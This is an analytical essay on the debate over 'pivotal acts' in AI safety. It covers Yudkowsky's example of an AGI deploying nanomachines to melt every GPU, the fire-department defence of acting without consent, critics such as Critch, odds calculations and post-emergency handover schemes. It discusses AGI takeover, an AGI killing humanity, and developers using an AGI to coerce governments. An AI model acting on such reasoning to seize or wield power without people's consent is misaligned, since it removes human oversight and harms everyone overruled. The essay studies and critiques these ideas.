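# The necessity defense of pivotal acts in AI safety, and the critics' replies

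## What a pivotal act is, and what "necessity" means here

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single large action that permanently removes the danger of someone building an AI that would destroy humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and several colleagues hold that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful and controllable AI will have to perform such an act. Their best-known example is destroying other people's computers all over the world without the owners' consent. They defend such an act as a necessity that circumstances force on whoever is able to carry it out. Their critics answer that people who wanted to rule without anyone's agreement have always claimed to have no choice.

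The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of giving such a system goals that are safe for humanity. An unaligned AGI is one whose makers failed at that task, even if they meant well. The field's standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which grows powerful enough to turn everything within its reach into them. A careless or unlucky developer could cause such a disaster as easily as a malicious one, so the argument is about stopping everyone from building an unaligned AGI, which is why the proposed remedies are so drastic.

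### The definition, and how it changed

Yudkowsky set out the term on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* currently uses it for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which in practice means good events that settle a win for humanity or drastically raise the chance of one. Arbital calls this a guarded definition, meaning that its limits are deliberately narrow, because Yudkowsky worried that researchers and grant-seekers would stretch the term to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. Somebody studying unemployment among truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. That reasoning may be correct, but the work still wouldn't be a pivotal act, because it would have only a small effect on a large pool of causes.

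A card game illustrates how large a change must be to count as pivotal. Someone deals from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces stand for superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for catastrophic ones. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, because the odds would barely change.

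The examples on the page are more varied than the later dispute suggests. One is an AI that scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes outside. This would not save the world by itself, since the copies might fail, but it would greatly improve the odds. The list also includes enhancing human intelligence far beyond the present maximum and preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily", but it does not include curing cancer. Yudkowsky ranks a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as only a borderline case and gives no reason there, although this is the example closest to what many of his critics would prefer.

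Until 16 November 2021, the definition covered any event that decided the long-run future, for better or worse, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe also counted as "pivotal". This made it awkward to ask how hard pivotal acts are, since destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it. An editor then, with Yudkowsky's agreement, limited the term to good events and moved the bad ones under "existential catastrophe".

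Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, dated the entry to 2015, first heard people discuss the idea in 2020, and thought that most had picked the term up from context rather than from the entry. In conversation, it usually has the narrower sense given at the start of this section. MIRI likewise describes pivotal acts, in its index to a series of debates from 2021, as actions that keep any future AGI from destroying the world. "Permanently" here only requires a halt to last until somebody has solved alignment.

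The Arbital definition doesn't require force or an actor working alone. Those features come from the particular acts that Yudkowsky and others think would succeed. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and the best-known critic of the idea from inside the field, instead defines a pivotal act as a world-changing step by one person, institution or AI system. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the term means. A defender who says that the world needs a pivotal act may mean only that something has to change the odds drastically, while a critic takes the same sentence as a plan for one company to do it.

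### Why the example is melting GPUs

On 5 September 2021, in a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment than he was, Yudkowsky gave an example of an act that would be powerful enough. The act was to build self-replicating machines at the scale of molecules, release them into the open air, and have them melt every graphics processing unit (GPU) on Earth and nothing else. Developers train and run most large AI systems on GPUs.

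He did not propose to melt GPUs. The machines would meet endless complications in the open world, and building an AI that could steer them safely would take far more alignment work than some other act would. He said he had an easier act in mind but did not name it. He used melting GPUs as a stand-in because it demanded similar power and was similarly far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can advocate in public without being dismissed. The stand-in also let him tell anyone who was outraged that he was not actually planning to do it. Later, in a comment under Critch's essay, he added that he had chosen the phrase to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and complained that gentler proposals sound gentle only because their proponents leave them vague.

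That complaint has some merit, but a plea of necessity normally includes the claim that nothing less harmful would work, and outsiders cannot check this claim when the advocate describes only a stand-in for the actual act. Readers have also been unsure how literally to take the example. Critch could not tell whether Yudkowsky was advocating that AGI developers plan to burn other people's GPUs, and thought his words could certainly be read that way.

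In an online discussion in November 2021, a commenter suggested destroying each chip factory with a nuclear weapon, which would need no AI. Yudkowsky replied that he would not call this pivotal, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories and be back in the same position, or better algorithms would by then let the surviving GPUs run an AGI. He contrasted this with machines that melted the existing GPU farms and prevented anyone from assembling a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban.

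The commenter replied, fairly, that if AGI is between six months and two years away, a ten-year delay multiplies the time for solving alignment by between five and twenty. By the card-game test, a delay that moved the odds from 10% to 90% would be pivotal whether or not the factories were rebuilt. Their underlying disagreement was therefore about what researchers would do with an extra decade. If ten years is enough, more measures would be sufficient, including some that need neither an AGI nor a nuclear strike, such as a treaty that held for that long.

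### Three claims in one word

People who call a pivotal act "necessary" may be making any of three claims. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* told Critch that many people think a pivotal act is necessary, even if he might not, and guessed that most of them were unwilling to discuss their views for fear of how the discussion would go. To see the three claims separately, suppose an officer fighting a city fire blows up a row of houses to make a firebreak. He believes that the fire will reach the next street, that nothing else will stop it, and that he may therefore destroy the houses without the owners' permission. He could be right that the fire will spread but wrong that nothing else will stop it, because there is enough water to put it out. Even if he is right about both, a court might still find that the decision was not his to make.

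The *prediction* is that someone else will build unaligned AGI unless something stops them. Evidence about costs, the spread of know-how and developers' intentions bears on it. In the September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years. After that, he thought, too many would have code that could destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence.

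The *options claim* is that nothing else would stop them. It covers everything anyone might try, so it is at most as reliable as the search for alternatives behind it. Yudkowsky hedges it, saying that no act humans could perform without AGI exists "so far as I can tell". Even if he is right, this shows only that the act needs an AGI, not whether one developer, an alliance of governments or some new international body should control the system and give the order. Ruling out the last two requires a separate political argument. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, relies on one in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), where he writes that a competent worldwide collaboration would be ideal, but that without one the job falls to whoever is at "ground zero".

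The *justification* is that acting without consent is therefore permitted. This is a moral claim, so forecasting alone cannot establish it. It also requires a moral principle, such as that a large enough disaster entitles whoever can prevent it to override everyone else. Someone could accept the prediction and the options claim but reject this principle, or accept the principle but deny that it applies to an actor whose AGI might be misaligned without the actor knowing.

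Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) makes the gaps in the standard argument clear. Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI, although he would speak of what "the world allows" rather than what the leading group allows. He denies that the first group to build a safe AGI should therefore use it to destroy its rivals' hardware, since outsiders who had seen convincing evidence could help impose controls. He thus accepts the prediction but rejects the options claim, which was unstated in the argument as he had heard it.

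One reader objected that the people he was describing had committed no fallacy and were just much more pessimistic than he was about persuading global institutions to act. That seems correct, and it makes the dispute easier to resolve. The options claim was an unstated premise, and once it is stated, both sides can offer evidence about it.

In this report, consent means agreement by the people affected, given directly or through institutions that answer to them. Vanguardism is the view that a small group with superior understanding may act on everyone else's behalf and exercise power over them. Defenders of pivotal acts reject that label, and much of their dispute with critics is about whether necessity separates their position from vanguardism.

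### The dispute from 2021 to 2026

Yudkowsky had held his views on pivotal acts for several years before they reached a wide audience. Most of the public argument took place in a single year.

- **September 2021 to March 2022.** MIRI researchers debated the difficulty of alignment with outside researchers in online chats. The conversation in which Yudkowsky introduced melting GPUs appeared on the forum LessWrong on 15 November 2021, the day before the change to the Arbital entry. The last of the logs, Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, followed on 2 March 2022.
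- **April 2022.** Critch published his case against AGI developers who intend to carry out pivotal acts.
- **June 2022.** Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, included the demand for a pivotal act. On 17 June Critch answered with the idea of a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each bring about part of the change.
- **October 2022.** Soares replied to the charge that a small group would be taking control of the future. Within a week Haydn Belfield, who argued for an agreement between states before anyone deploys AGI, called planning on a pivotal act "risky and dangerous" in a comment below the essay.

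Since then the argument has continued more quietly. On LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index page, the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky has 261 points and 152 comments. An August 2025 post by the user otto.barten, which urged readers to reconsider the pivotal act and offered a revised version, has 11 points and two comments. Votes on one forum are a poor measure of who has changed their mind. Several 2025 posts on AI safety strategy still linked to Critch's second essay, and in July 2026 LessWrong's copy of the Arbital entry still had its 2021 wording.

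The debate has produced three positions. Defenders hold that whoever first controls an AGI must stop everyone else from building an unaligned one, by force if necessary, because nobody else will do it in time. Critics hold that the people who would wield this power cannot substitute their own claim of necessity for the consent of those they would wield it over. Critch and others in between accept that the world has to change course, but want many institutions to bring that about rather than a single developer acting for them all.

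## The defenders' argument from necessity

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* contains the fullest written version of the defenders' case, although he called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and most of it is about why alignment is hard. The reasoning that leads to a pivotal act takes up a handful of items near the start. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended it against critics in online comments and supplied some of the steps that the list leaves out. Put in order, the argument runs:

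1. An AGI will kill everyone unless its makers have solved alignment, and they are not on course to solve it in time (a prediction).
2. The ability to build an AGI will spread to weaker and weaker actors (a prediction).
3. If the leading developers hold back, they delay the danger without removing it (a claim about options).
4. No weak or harmless action would stop everyone else (a claim about options).
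5. So whoever first controls an AGI must use it for a strong action that does stop everyone else.

If the four premises are true and complete, it follows that humanity will die unless somebody acts. Justifying action without consent also requires a moral premise, which Bensinger tried to supply by comparing the situation to a fire.

### From a lethal AGI to a strong act

Yudkowsky has three main reasons for expecting AGI to be lethal. First, AI systems do not stop improving at the human level. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Second, a sufficiently capable system would not need to start with factories or an army, because anything with an internet connection can pay or persuade people to build things for it. Third, engineers normally learn from their failures, but no one would survive to learn from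 the first serious failure of a system that can kill everyone.

He expects people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His first premise is therefore about what people will manage in the time they have, and any delay that researchers use well makes that premise less likely to be true. He also sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

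One commenter objected that the argument only works if all AIs share the goal of destroying humanity. Bensinger replied that it doesn't require this, because he expects an AGI's goals to be more or less random by default and thinks most random goals would lead a powerful system to destroy humanity along the way. This forecast is still disputed. A review in Lawfare of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question also affects the claims about options, since people who had seen a smaller disaster might agree to things they would refuse today.

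To support the second premise, Yudkowsky points out that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Bensinger expects that consumers will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a mass-market personal computer.

This premise greatly changes the odds of extinction, even if alignment is fairly easy. Suppose that each builder has a chance *f* of making an AGI that kills everyone, independently of the others. With *n* builders, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 10%, the chance of extinction is 10% with one builder, 41% with five, 88% with twenty, and more than 99% with fifty.

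The calculation assumes that safe AGIs do nothing about later ones. A critic who debated Bensinger rejected this assumption because he expected governments and corporations to keep a sizable lead over individuals. He thought their stronger AIs could then contain a weaker one by denying it resources and exposing its plans. If he is right, the number of builders matters much less than how far ahead the careful builders are.

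The third premise has an exception. Yudkowsky says that if all the powerful actors refrain together, they only push back the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely worldwide. This leaves open the possibility that a worldwide halt could work, even though restraint by the leaders alone could not. Some of his critics would like governments to agree on roughly such a halt, but in 2022 he plainly didn't regard it as a realistic option.

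His case for the fourth premise uses Facebook's AI laboratory as the example of a rival, because its leaders openly dismissed AGI safety. A careful developer can build an AI as harmless as a sponge, he argues, but that won't stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. He also offers a general explanation for why nobody has found a weak pivotal act. If people could already stop every other developer, they would not need to wait for an AI. If they cannot, because opponents about as capable as they are stand in the way, they need a system that can do things they could not have worked out themselves, and such a system is not weak enough to be safe by default. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents that.

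This explanation assumes that the opposition is fixed. A rival who resists controls today might accept them after an accident or after seeing better evidence, neither of which requires a more capable machine. The explanation also doesn't rule out that a combination of weak acts would be enough, even if no single one would be.

A commenter who wanted people to drop the term "pivotal act" made a similar point, saying that heroic changes are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. Bensinger answered that general lessons about complex systems ignore nearly everything known about this particular one, and that people who rely too heavily on such lessons die when they meet an exception. He could see no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate step. The commenter replied that engineers make nuclear power plants safe with many layers of defense that keep failures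 from spreading, and that although a heroic emergency crew can sometimes save a plant, most of the safety comes from elsewhere. Bensinger is right that a rule of thumb can have exceptions, which is a reason to distrust it, but the defenders still need evidence that layers of defense would fail in this case.

### The fire department

Bensinger was responding to the view that it is "a little odd" for someone to make decisions with huge effects on people who had no say in them. He thought that seeming a little odd mattered very little compared with the death of every human being. He wrote that a fire department isn't a government, and that sometimes it should put out the fire first and get everyone's input afterwards, instead of holding a vote on its methods while the building burns down.

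By "putting out the fire" he meant only preventing something from killing all humans in the near future. He did not include curing cancer or ending hunger, even though he regarded a two-year delay in curing cancer as an incredible tragedy. The permission he had in mind therefore covers only the emergency, and whether the people who act would stop afterwards is a separate question. He also observed, correctly, that governments can be involved without asking the whole population to vote on technical questions, and most critics would accept this.

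The analogy is apt in one respect. In an emergency, taking too long to decide can do as much damage as deciding wrongly, and nobody thinks that a fire crew wrongs the residents by failing to poll them. But the crew doesn't need to poll them because it already has their consent. A town sets up its fire department by law, pays for it, decides in advance when it may break down doors, and can dismiss a chief who abuses the power. An AGI developer who destroyed other people's computers would have no comparable consent, and would be closer to a private citizen acting on his own authority.

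People sometimes forgive a neighbor who breaks down a door to reach a fire, mostly because everyone else can see the fire too. An inspector can also confirm the next day that there was one. The danger from AGI, by contrast, is a forecast about which well-informed people disagree. If a pivotal act succeeded, nobody could easily check whether the world would have ended without it.

Fire crews also know that water puts out fires. On Yudkowsky's own account, the developer would be using a system that is capable of killing everyone and that nobody has tried at that level before, so using it might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

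None of this shows that the act would be wrong in a real emergency. It does suggest that defenders could claim the authority of a fire department only if governments decided beforehand who may act, on what evidence, and under whose supervision. That would be a smaller request than a worldwide halt. The four premises do not rule it out, although Yudkowsky had his own reasons for expecting governments to refuse.

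### Bensinger's challenge to critics

Bensinger also asked critics what humanity should do instead. The person he was debating had described safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness and alignment. Bensinger did not dispute this. He said that a successful pivotal act would need all of those layers, and that an indefinite pause on the spread of AGI would also be an ongoing process, though one that began with a sudden step.

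He wanted a concrete scenario. If consumers will one day be able to train a world-destroying AGI at home, what is the most likely way that somebody prevents it, or that things go well anyway? He also wanted people to say explicitly if they thought this would never become possible, or if they were willing to die in the worlds where it did in order to concentrate on the other worlds.

The critic expected stronger AIs to contain weaker ones. He also thought that governments could be competent, citing the small number of nuclear-armed countries and the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, though he acknowledged the weak regulation of experiments that make viruses more dangerous as a counterexample. His plan was to solve the technical problems, convince the heads of the few organizations able to build AGI that the solutions were necessary, and then have governments control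 computing power and monitor large projects. He admitted that this would be difficult. He said he would be "much more open to dramatic pivotal acts" if he turned out to be wrong and one laboratory was about to invent an AGI that could destroy the world.

The critic agreed with Bensinger that extreme danger could justify extreme action, but disagreed about how likely that danger was and what else might work. He also questioned Bensinger's preferred pivotal act, which depended on using AI to run emulations of human brains. He doubted that this would be possible before AI became dangerous, and did not see how the operators would find every AGI project in time.

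The challenge is a reasonable test of the options claim, because a critic who cannot describe any way for things to go well has given little reason to believe that there is one. But a critic's failure to answer it only shows that this critic hasn't thought of an alternative, and someone who wants to override everyone else's wishes would ordinarily have to show that he had looked for one himself. Defenders also need a concrete scenario of their own, and Yudkowsky has chosen not to disclose the act he considers easiest.

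### What the numbers require

The choice is easier to examine with three quantities:

- *q* is the chance that rivals cause human extinction if nobody stops them.
- *s* is the chance that humanity survives if someone attempts the act.
- *g* is the chance that humanity survives through an agreement to stop or control AGI.

Doing nothing leaves humanity with a survival chance of 1 − *q*, so the act is better whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. If *q* is 95%, an act with a 6% chance of success is worth attempting, even though it would probably fail and might itself kill everyone. The same act would be indefensible if *q* were 10%, because it would cut humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 6%.

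It is easy to overestimate *s*, because several things have to go right in sequence. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AGI does what its operators intend, a 25% chance that they can use it without someone stopping them, and a 50% chance that the resulting halt lasts long enough. Multiplying these gives an *s* of 5%. A lasting halt can't be taken for granted. When Yudkowsky discussed melting GPUs in 2021, commenters pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work and that chip designers would study the machines doing the melting to get around them. One reply was that anyone able to melt the world's GPUs could also make whatever further moves were needed. That may be so, but the operators would then have to keep their power and go on using it.

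The fourth premise also lowers *s*. If only a very powerful AGI can stop everyone, then attempting the act means running a very powerful AGI, and a mistake would be fatal. If that AGI killed everyone in half of all attempts, *s* would be at most 50%, and the act would make sense only to someone who put *q* above 50%. And if alignment is so hard that rivals are nearly certain to fail, the leader is likely to fail too. The act looks best when the leader is much better at alignment than everyone who would follow, or when so many would follow that even a small risk from each adds up.

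Beating inaction isn't enough, because the act must also beat *g*. Take *q* as 95% throughout:

| Chance of survival if someone attempts the act (*s*) | Chance of survival through agreement (*g*) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | The act is far better than any alternative |
| 30% | 25% | The act is best, by five percentage points |
| 30% | 40% | The act beats doing nothing, but agreement is better |

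Only the first row resembles a necessity, because every alternative there leads to disaster. In the second row, the act is the best option, but the alternative would save humanity one time in four. Given the stakes, a person could reasonably think that raising the chance of survival by five percentage points justifies overriding everyone's consent. He would then be weighing a benefit against a wrong, which is an ordinary and contestable moral judgment, and he could not truthfully say that he had no choice.

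The second row also assumes that the actor must pick one option and stay with it. Suppose instead that people try for an agreement first, and that if it fails there is a chance *r* that the act is still possible. If we count every other case as lost, the chance of survival is *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r* × *s*. With *g* at 25% and *s* at 30%, this is higher than 30% as long as *r* is more than about 22%, so trying for an agreement first is better unless waiting is very likely to close the window for the act. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that waiting is very likely to close it, since he wants the act to happen while only one or a few actors have AGI. But nobody can carry out the act until somebody has an AGI they can control, so time spent seeking an agreement before then doesn't use up any of the window.

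### The odds that people give

Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of superintelligent AI killing everyone at 99.5%, and Soares puts it "above 95 percent". Soares objected to calling it a risk, and compared the situation to a car speeding toward a cliff.

AI researchers as a group are much less pessimistic. AI Impacts, a research organization that has surveyed them since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Answers varied widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%,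 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The survey's responses date from December 2024, only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the organization thinks it probably reached too few people from the leading companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates from several people who have worked at those companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

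If each of these figures is taken at face value as *q*, the act needs the following chance of success to beat doing nothing:

| Estimate | *q* | *s* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Soares | above 95% | 5% at most |
| Williams | 70% | 30% |
| Irving | about 50% | about 50% |
| Surveyed researchers, upper quartile | 25% | 75% |
| Surveyed researchers, median | 10% | 90% |
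| Surveyed researchers, lower quartile | 1% | 99% |

A defender could fairly object to the lower rows. *q* is the chance of extinction if nobody stops the rivals, and only Williams clearly estimated that. The researchers were asked about the future they expect, which may include governments stepping in. A commenter on Hanania's article made this point, and some evidence supports it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was rapid. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

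Correcting for this raises *q*, but the claim of necessity still fails. Suppose a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks there is a 50% chance that people will intervene successfully. All of the 10% comes from the half of cases in which they don't, so his *q* is 20%. For his *q* to reach 95%, he would have to think the danger is about 89% likely to be averted. Some of that 89% might be the chance that nobody builds AGI. But to the extent that it reflects confidence in governments, his *g* is also high, which makes the act unnecessary for a different reason.

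So the conclusion depends on both *q* and *g*. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of *q* but is more hopeful about governments should work for an agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares now seem to favor that option too. The Vox article describes them as arguing that safety research is nowhere near ready to control a superintelligence, and that the only reasonable course is to stop all efforts to build one, including by bombing data centers if necessary. That position still involves force, but it rules out a developer building an AGI and using it against the rest. If *s* is close to zero, even a poor chance of a worldwide halt is better than attempting a pivotal act.

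### Yudkowsky's doubts that anyone would allow it

In the November 2021 discussion of melting GPUs, a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the team that carried out the act. He thought that without such backing, the nearest authorities would arrest the team, seize the AGI and use it for something else.

Yudkowsky largely agreed about the obstacle. He did not see any of the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their local governments, "knowingly going along with any pivotal act executed deliberately", although he expected them to be content to keep making an AI more powerful until it destroyed the world by accident. He said that even solving alignment would leave a social problem, which looked much less impossible but which he did not know how to solve. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, setting up an isolated team inside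 the company or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The commenter objected that a small country that had just destroyed a great deal of other people's property would be under huge pressure, and that any major power would be tempted to take the AGI from it.

He also told Yudkowsky that he hadn't realized the idea had a significant political component, and suggested saying so more often, for instance on Arbital. He worried that somebody might solve alignment and the world would still end because nobody had been working on the politics.

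These remarks count against reading the argument as a plan to take power. Someone with such a plan would not normally announce that he saw no realistic way to carry it out, or that every owner and government involved would refuse. The remarks fit better with Yudkowsky's own account, which is that he estimated how powerful an AGI would have to be to save the world and concluded that nobody was close to building one safely.

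The fire analogy works partly because we assume that the residents would consent if there were time to ask them. Yudkowsky expected the relevant authorities to refuse, which makes the problem of consent worse. The arrangements he could imagine, an isolated team and an emergency pact, are ways of getting around that refusal, which he treated as a practical difficulty rather than a reason to stop. He also remarked that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things, or credibly threaten to. Anyone who succeeded would therefore have the power to coerce every government on Earth, whatever their motives.

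Political refusal also lowers *s*, since an act that nobody will permit is harder to carry out. Defenders might say that it lowers *g* by just as much, because governments that don't understand the danger will not sign a treaty about it either. That is plausible, but a government that understood the danger well enough to back a pivotal act would also understand it well enough to negotiate. The act would therefore have official support largely in the circumstances where an agreement has the best chance. It is most clearly necessary when every government has refused to listen, and the developer would then have to carry it out against all of them.

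## The defenders' answer to the charge of elite rule

People who hear the argument for a pivotal act often ask why a handful of people should have so much control over the future. Soares wrote *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* because he kept having to answer that question. He noticed that some people raise the same objection to building an aligned AGI at all.

He concedes that it is "morally imperative" that a small group not directly decide how the future goes. But he also believes that humanity will survive only if a small group acts, so he separates stopping the disaster from deciding what happens afterwards.

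### An emergency step and a handover

In the emergency step, whoever controls the AGI prevents anyone from destroying the world with another one. In the handover, they pass the question of what humanity should do with its future to "some healthy process" that lets people keep changing their moral views. Soares wants them to make no lasting decisions until the danger, and with it the time pressure, has passed. He thinks this restraint alone would solve much of the problem.

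He fears lock-in, in which one group fixes its values or power so firmly that later generations cannot change them. He asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. A corporation, government or nation that did the same today would cause a similar tragedy, as would present-day humanity as a whole.

The Roman example is a good argument against lock-in, but it also shows how much the handover would have to achieve. Roman morals lapsed because later people could discard them, whether or not any emperor would have approved. A developer who wanted to allow the same kind of moral progress would have to give other people the power to overrule him.

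Soares also says that design by committee would go badly, judging by how committee-run institutions perform today, and that an immediate, binding worldwide vote on every aspect of the future would not work. He is probably right about both, but few critics are asking for either. Authorizing an emergency action in advance, as a town does for its fire department, doesn't require a committee to design the action. Soares supports modest efforts at coordination but thinks a single global project covering all the relevant work is out of reach.

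There is also a case against postponing every lasting decision. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a post that introduces a longer paper, suggests that the start of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, may be the last time when nobody knows who will come out ahead. People who make a deal before they know this tend to divide things for mutual benefit, but once they know, the division depends on bargaining power. The post therefore favors allowing some early deals, with a way to void any that were clearly misconceived from the start.

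This counts against Soares's order of events. After the emergency step, the developer would have nearly all the bargaining power, and everyone else would have to rely on the developer's goodwill for a fair handover. They would need to trust the developer less if a binding promise made beforehand had settled who would take part. Such a promise needn't lock in anyone's values, because it could specify who decides and leave the decisions to them.

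### Coherent extrapolated volition

Soares leaves the details of the handover out of his essay because, in his experience, many people hear any specific proposal as coming from one more political faction, "some weird technologist green" alongside the blues and reds. He expects that anyone who thinks hard about how a small group could use such power decently will reinvent ideas that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had long ago.

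The best known of these is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in a 2004 paper of that name. An AI that followed it would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. To explain "volition", Yudkowsky described a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. The man's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

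CEV applies this idea to everyone alive:

1. The AI predicts what each person would want with better information and more time to reflect.
2. It looks for wishes that a great many of these improved people would share and few would strongly oppose.
3. It acts on those wishes, and does not act where its predictions are too uncertain or people would still disagree.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to find more agreement before taking actions that would constrain the future more narrowly. He also meant CEV only as a starting point, which the people it modeled could replace.

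Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition partly to keep the programmers from hijacking humanity's destiny and to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who would write the AI. If every group would program the same procedure, and that procedure takes everyone's wishes into account, nobody gains much by building the AI first. Soares makes a similar point when he says that if developers do their job correctly, "it shouldn't matter who does the job".

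CEV would require the people in power to give their own wishes no more weight than a stranger's, and to accept results they disliked. The 2004 paper discussed letting one person, a "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome and veto it, but not alter it. Arbital's article on CEV describes it as too complicated for the first AGI anyone builds, and suggests it as a goal for a project's second AGI. The developers would therefore use a simpler system to end the emergency, then remain in control while somebody solved a harder alignment problem.

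CEV also does not involve asking anyone for consent. It relies on a prediction of what people would agree to if they were wiser. A defender can say that this takes people more seriously than a vote does, since voters are often misinformed about what would get them what they want. But a voter who thinks the count is wrong can demand a recount, while someone who thinks the AI has misjudged his deeper wishes has no way to prove it, because the procedure allows the AI to set aside his present objection.

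### The long reflection

Soares also refers readers to the long reflection, an idea that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, describes in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first make the risk of extinction or permanent collapse low and keep it low. They then work out, by ordinary argument and study, what kind of future would be best, and only then try to achieve it. Most people would get on with other things during the second stage. Humanity could move on without a complete answer, but it would need enough confidence in the general direction before taking any irreversible step.

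The long reflection is closer to consent than CEV is, because people would do this thinking themselves. The task of whoever had carried out the pivotal act would also differ, because they would have to keep preventing everyone from building unaligned AGI, possibly for generations, while leaving people free to argue about everything else, including whether the ban and its enforcers should continue. They would also have to stop any faction from ending the discussion early by force, without becoming such a faction themselves.

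Soares prefers a short reflection if that is enough. He suggests that the reflection might take little calendar time if uploaded humans (people whose minds run as software) or aligned AIs did much of the thinking. At 10,000 times normal speed, the figure in Arbital's example of copied researchers, a thousand years of thought would take about five weeks.

That would greatly shorten the period in which one group held emergency power, but it would leave almost everyone out of the discussion. People living at normal speed would have five weeks to follow a thousand years of argument, and whoever chose which minds to upload would have chosen the participants. A slower reflection could include everyone, but somebody would have to enforce the ban for much longer. The essay doesn't say how to make this tradeoff. Because the choice affects who governs and for how long, it seems that a small group shouldn't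 make it alone.

### How strong the evidence about motives is

Both processes depend on the people in power being willing to start them. Soares thinks that they probably would be, if they had managed to solve alignment at all. He considers failure at that stage by far the likeliest outcome. His reasons for optimism about the handover include the good record of human science on hard problems when it has time, and the progress that a small number of researchers have already made on how to pass the decision on. The rest of his case is about character:

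- Anyone who solves alignment has shown rare competence and sanity, and he thinks these go together with a willingness to give up control.
- Most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, and people capable of saving the world are likelier to realize this.
- As far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid leaving their fingerprints on the future. They take egalitarianism, moral humility, and concern for future and non-biological minds for granted.

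He grants that someone could explain all this cynically, but says that a cynic would not have predicted it in advance.

A cynic might well have predicted some of this, since people who want power usually promise to use it for everyone, and they give up nothing by promising this before they have any. If 99% of sincere people and 80% of insincere people would profess these ideals, hearing someone profess them should raise the probability that he is sincere from 50% to only about 55%. Soares does have better evidence than professions, though. Yudkowsky published CEV when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and he and others have spent years on the details of giving away a power that nobody had, when a slogan would have been enough to look harmless.

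The link between competence and willingness to give up control is more doubtful. The kind of alignment a pivotal act requires is that the AGI does what its operators intend, and a would-be dictator needs that as much as anyone. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have long argued that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. Humans may differ, since they have similar brains and upbringings, and people who think carefully about moral uncertainty are plausibly more reluctant to impose their views. But the link would have to hold among the people who end up in control of an AGI, and they will have got there partly by raising money, outpacing rivals and wanting very much to be first.

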